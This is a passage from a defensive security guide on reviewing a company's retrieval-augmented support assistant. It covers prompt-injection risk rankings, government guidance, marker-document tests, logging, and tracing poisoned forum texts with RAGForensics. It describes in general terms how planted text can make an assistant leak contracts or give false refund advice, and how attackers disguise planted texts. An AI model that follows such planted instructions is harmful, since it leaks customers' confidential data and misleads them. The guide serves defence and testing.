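Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that this time the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. The project leaders gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incidents one quarter, so that a single noisy year of data couldn't outweigh the vote.

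With those weights, a risk can score high with almost no support from the incidents. If the vote and the incidents are each scored from 0 to 1, a risk with 1 for the vote and 0 for incidents would get 0.75 overall, while one with 0.5 for the vote and 1 for incidents would get 0.625.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but a ranking based only on incidents would have left it out of the top ten. According to the OWASP document, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases and "the public count understates the risk".

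That may be true, but the incident count can't confirm it, because a high count would also have justified ranking prompt injection first. Another explanation for the low count is that victims don't notice attacks. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) warn that indirect prompt injection can change a model's behaviour in subtle ways that may not be obvious to the user. In the Rovo demonstration, the reopened conversation showed no sign of the theft. Serious attacks may also still be uncommon. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to extract private data among more than 15,000 planted instructions on the web.

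The router company's priorities depend on which explanation is correct. If existing defences are keeping the count low, it should maintain them. If victims are failing to notice attacks, better logs are more urgent. If attacks are uncommon, the company has some time, though a single leaked contract would still be serious. Blocking outside images and keeping good logs make sense in all three cases.

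Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. According to Invicti, practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. That supports ranking false refund advice high even if nobody attacks the forum, because the assistant can get refund terms wrong without any planted text.

### Using the government guidance

NIST gives reviewers precise terms for attackers' goals and capabilities, but deliberately doesn't cover how an organisation should decide whether to use a system given its risks. Its most useful advice for choosing controls is that designers may want to assume indirect prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text, because current defences don't offer full protection against it. Invicti quotes similar advice from the OWASP document: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

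The router company can apply this by requiring at least one control outside the model for each of its top threats, such as code that removes the email tool once a contract is in the prompt.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends using authoritative sources where possible, logging the path that data follows through a system, and recording changes in a signed, append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones. It also recommends using hashes to detect tampering, and generally classifying a system's output at the same level as its input, so that an answer based on a contract would be as confidential as the contract.

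Much of the guidance is about training data, and some of it is hard to apply to a support assistant. The company can't limit itself to authoritative sources, because customers describe their problems in emails. An append-only ledger conflicts with a customer's right to have personal data erased, and operators may need to delete old material, according to the same guidance. The company could avoid most of that conflict by recording only document numbers, hashes and dates in the ledger and keeping the text elsewhere.

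The guidance also advises against storing suspicious data, but the company needs its restricted store of malicious texts for investigations.

### Testing with marker documents

Reviewers can add a made-up word to the harmless document used to test deletion, the one about an invented product, and then search for that word to see where the document's text has gone. NIST describes a similar method for training data, in which researchers insert artificial, easily recognised examples called canaries and check whether the model later reproduces them.

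| Question | What the reviewer does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Does outside text reach the prompt? | Posts a forum thread about an invented router, waits for ingestion, and asks about its faults and its refund terms | The logged prompt contains the word, labelled as forum text, for the question about faults but not for the one about refunds |
| Does revoked access take effect? | Puts a marker contract in the folder, removes one account from the ACL, and repeats a question every ten minutes | The word disappears from that account's prompts within the promised time, in old conversations as well as new ones |
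| Is deletion complete? | Has the assistant summarise the document and save a note about it, deletes the original, and searches every store after the next refresh | Only the copies that the company meant to keep still contain the word |

The access test needs two accounts, one on the ACL and one not. Before the reviewer changes anything, only the account on the ACL should be able to retrieve the marker contract. Without this check, an empty result could simply mean that the search ranked the contract too low. If the reviewer removes that account's access at 10:00, repeats the query every 10 minutes, and last finds the marker word in the account's prompt at 10:40, the real delay is between 40 and 50 minutes, regardless of the figure in the documentation.

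In all three tests, the reviewer should look for the word in the retrieved chunks and the logged prompt as well as in the answer. Each source should have its own word, so that the reviewer can tell which source a misplaced word came from.

A made-up word is unusually easy for keyword search to find, so the reviewer should also ask about the invented product without using that word, as a customer would. On a public forum, the reviewer should label the thread as a test and remove it afterwards.

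Marker documents contain no instructions or persuasive falsehoods, so they can't show whether the model would follow an attacker's instructions or accept false claims. The company can test for both by running existing tools on a separate copy of the system with no real customer data. NIST lists two open-source tools, Garak and PyRIT. MITRE (2026) has developed test scenarios for prompt injection against organisations' chatbots and plans to release the code. NIST cautions that such tests may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time or luck would find. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one, which proves that there is a problem.

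### Recording the risk that remains

After testing, the company ranks the threats again with the controls in place. Some risk will remain. The engineers who built the assistant can explain it, but they aren't accountable if the company loses a reseller, so someone with the authority to spend money on reducing the risk or to switch off a feature should decide whether to accept it.

For the contract leak, the entry might record that an account manager can still paste an answer into an email, that the head of sales accepts this because account managers could already copy from the contracts, and that the decision lasts until December 2027. It should also include an event that would require reconsidering the decision sooner, such as a plan to let the assistant send email without review.

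If nobody is willing to sign, the company can remove the assistant's access to the contracts or its ability to send email, then run the ranking again.

### What to log

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that nobody can make an agent secure by inspecting it in advance, because its behaviour is never quite the same twice. He would focus on noticing failures quickly and finding their exact cause. This suits false refund advice, where a quick correction prevents most of the harm, but not the contract leak, where a single failure is enough to cause the harm. The router company needs preventive controls for the leak and good logs for both problems.

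For each answer, the log should record:

- who asked, and which roles they had at the time
- the question as typed, and the query that the application actually sent
- the version of each retrieved chunk, with its score and source
- the full prompt, and the versions of the model and the standing instructions
- every tool call, with the recipient or address, and any approval by a person
- the answer, including links and images

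Storage is cheap. Five chunks of 800 tokens take up about 16 kilobytes, so a complete record of one question might need 20 kilobytes. At 5,000 questions a day, the daily total is about 100 megabytes, or 37 gigabytes a year.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because these logs collect customers' emails and contract terms in one place. Under the NSA guidance on classification, the logs would need the same protection as the most sensitive text in them. The company could keep the prompts in a separate store that only investigators can open, and give engineers a version with document numbers in place of the text.

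Keeping logs for only a short time would protect customers but could leave an investigator without evidence. EchoLeak became public about five months after it was first reported to Microsoft, and by then a Microsoft customer that kept its logs for 30 days could no longer check the months before the fix. One compromise is to delete full prompts after a few months and keep the document numbers, tool calls and contacted addresses for a year.

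### Tracing a bad answer

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant said purchases could be refunded for up to 90 days, when the limit is 30. An employee confirms that the answer was wrong, then looks up the chunks used to generate it. One of them comes from a forum thread, which the application used because it didn't classify the question as a refund question. The labels added during ingestion show who posted the thread and when.

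If the application retrieved only five chunks, a person can find the one that caused a wrong answer by reading them. For larger numbers of complaints, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called RAGForensics. It takes a question and the wrong answer a user reported, and repeats the search. A language model then judges whether each result pushes towards the reported answer. The system sets aside the results that do and searches again, until it has as many harmless texts as the application normally retrieves.

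RAGForensics was tested on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with three kinds of attack, using 50 successful attacks for each combination and usually five planted texts per question. It classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly, flagging at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones. When attackers knew the method and tried to disguise their texts, it still classified at least 96.4% correctly and missed at most 4.7% of the planted ones.

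A simpler method, asking the model which texts it had used, missed between 17% and 33% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG. The sources an assistant names are therefore a poor substitute for a log of what it retrieved.

These results depend on the complaint being right. The researchers tell the judging model to ignore whether a text is true and consider only whether it supports the reported answer. If a customer who disliked the 30-day limit reported a correct answer as wrong, RAGForensics would probably flag the official refund page. The company should therefore use RAGForensics to find texts for a person to read, and never let it delete anything automatically.

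After removing the flagged texts, the system runs the original question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack didn't cause it and that the model probably learned something false in training. If the answer changes, a removed text caused the error, but this doesn't show that anyone meant harm, because removing an honest page with an old refund deadline would change the answer too. The page's edit history is better evidence of intent.

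RAGForensics can't trace attacks that aim to cause random errors, because it relies on the link between a planted text and a specific wrong answer. It also searches the knowledge base as it is when the investigation starts. If the poster has deleted the forum thread since the complaint, the new search may not find it, but a log of the original chunks would still identify it.

### Removing the source

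Once an employee confirms that the thread is the cause, the company should move it to the restricted store and clear the copies in caches and summaries. It should also look for related texts, such as other posts from the same account or wiki pages that repeat the same sentence.

Deleting the document an answer cites may be impossible because it may not exist in the knowledge base. MITRE D3FEND's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes text inside an ordinary document that the model mistakes for a separate search result. D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning*, which reproduces an ATLAS definition, includes these false entries among the content that attackers may place in indexed data. An investigator who can't find a cited document should search the retrieved chunks for its title and remove the document that contains the false entry. The application can also compare each citation with its own list of retrieved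 documents and raise an alert when one doesn't match.

To check the repair, an employee repeats the customer's question in several wordings and confirms that the removed thread is absent from the logged chunks. The employee then adds the question to the nightly test. The company can use the logs to find everyone else whose answer drew on the thread and send them a correction. If the thread led the assistant to send an email or take another action, someone has to deal with that separately, because removing the thread doesn't reverse it.

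The employee who closes the case should also find out which control failed. Here, the application missed a refund question, so the company might add the approved refund page to every prompt that mentions returning a product. If the company only bans the poster, the next person who registers could exploit the same gap.

### When to review again

NSA and its partners call for verification and validation each time new data enters a model. The router company receives emails all day, so it can't hold a security review for each one. It can run automatic checks on every new item and hold a review only when a change affects who can write, who can read, or what the assistant can do.

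| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new source, or more people able to write to an old one | The register, the list of adversaries and the ranking |
| A new tool, file format or way of displaying answers | The data flow, and all tests of how text can leave |
| A new group of users | The permission tests, with an account from that group |
| A new model, parser, embedding model or chunk size | The marker tests and the nightly questions |
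| A published attack on a similar product | The ranking, followed by a search of the logs |
| The end date of an approval or an accepted risk | The owner's decision |

A supplier may update a hosted model or file-parsing service without the company changing anything, and NIST points out that an evaluation measures weaknesses only at a particular moment. The company can detect some of these updates by running the marker tests every week and comparing the results with earlier ones. If a hidden word in a test file starts to reach the prompt, the parser's behaviour has probably changed, and an employee should find out why before the assistant reads more outside files.
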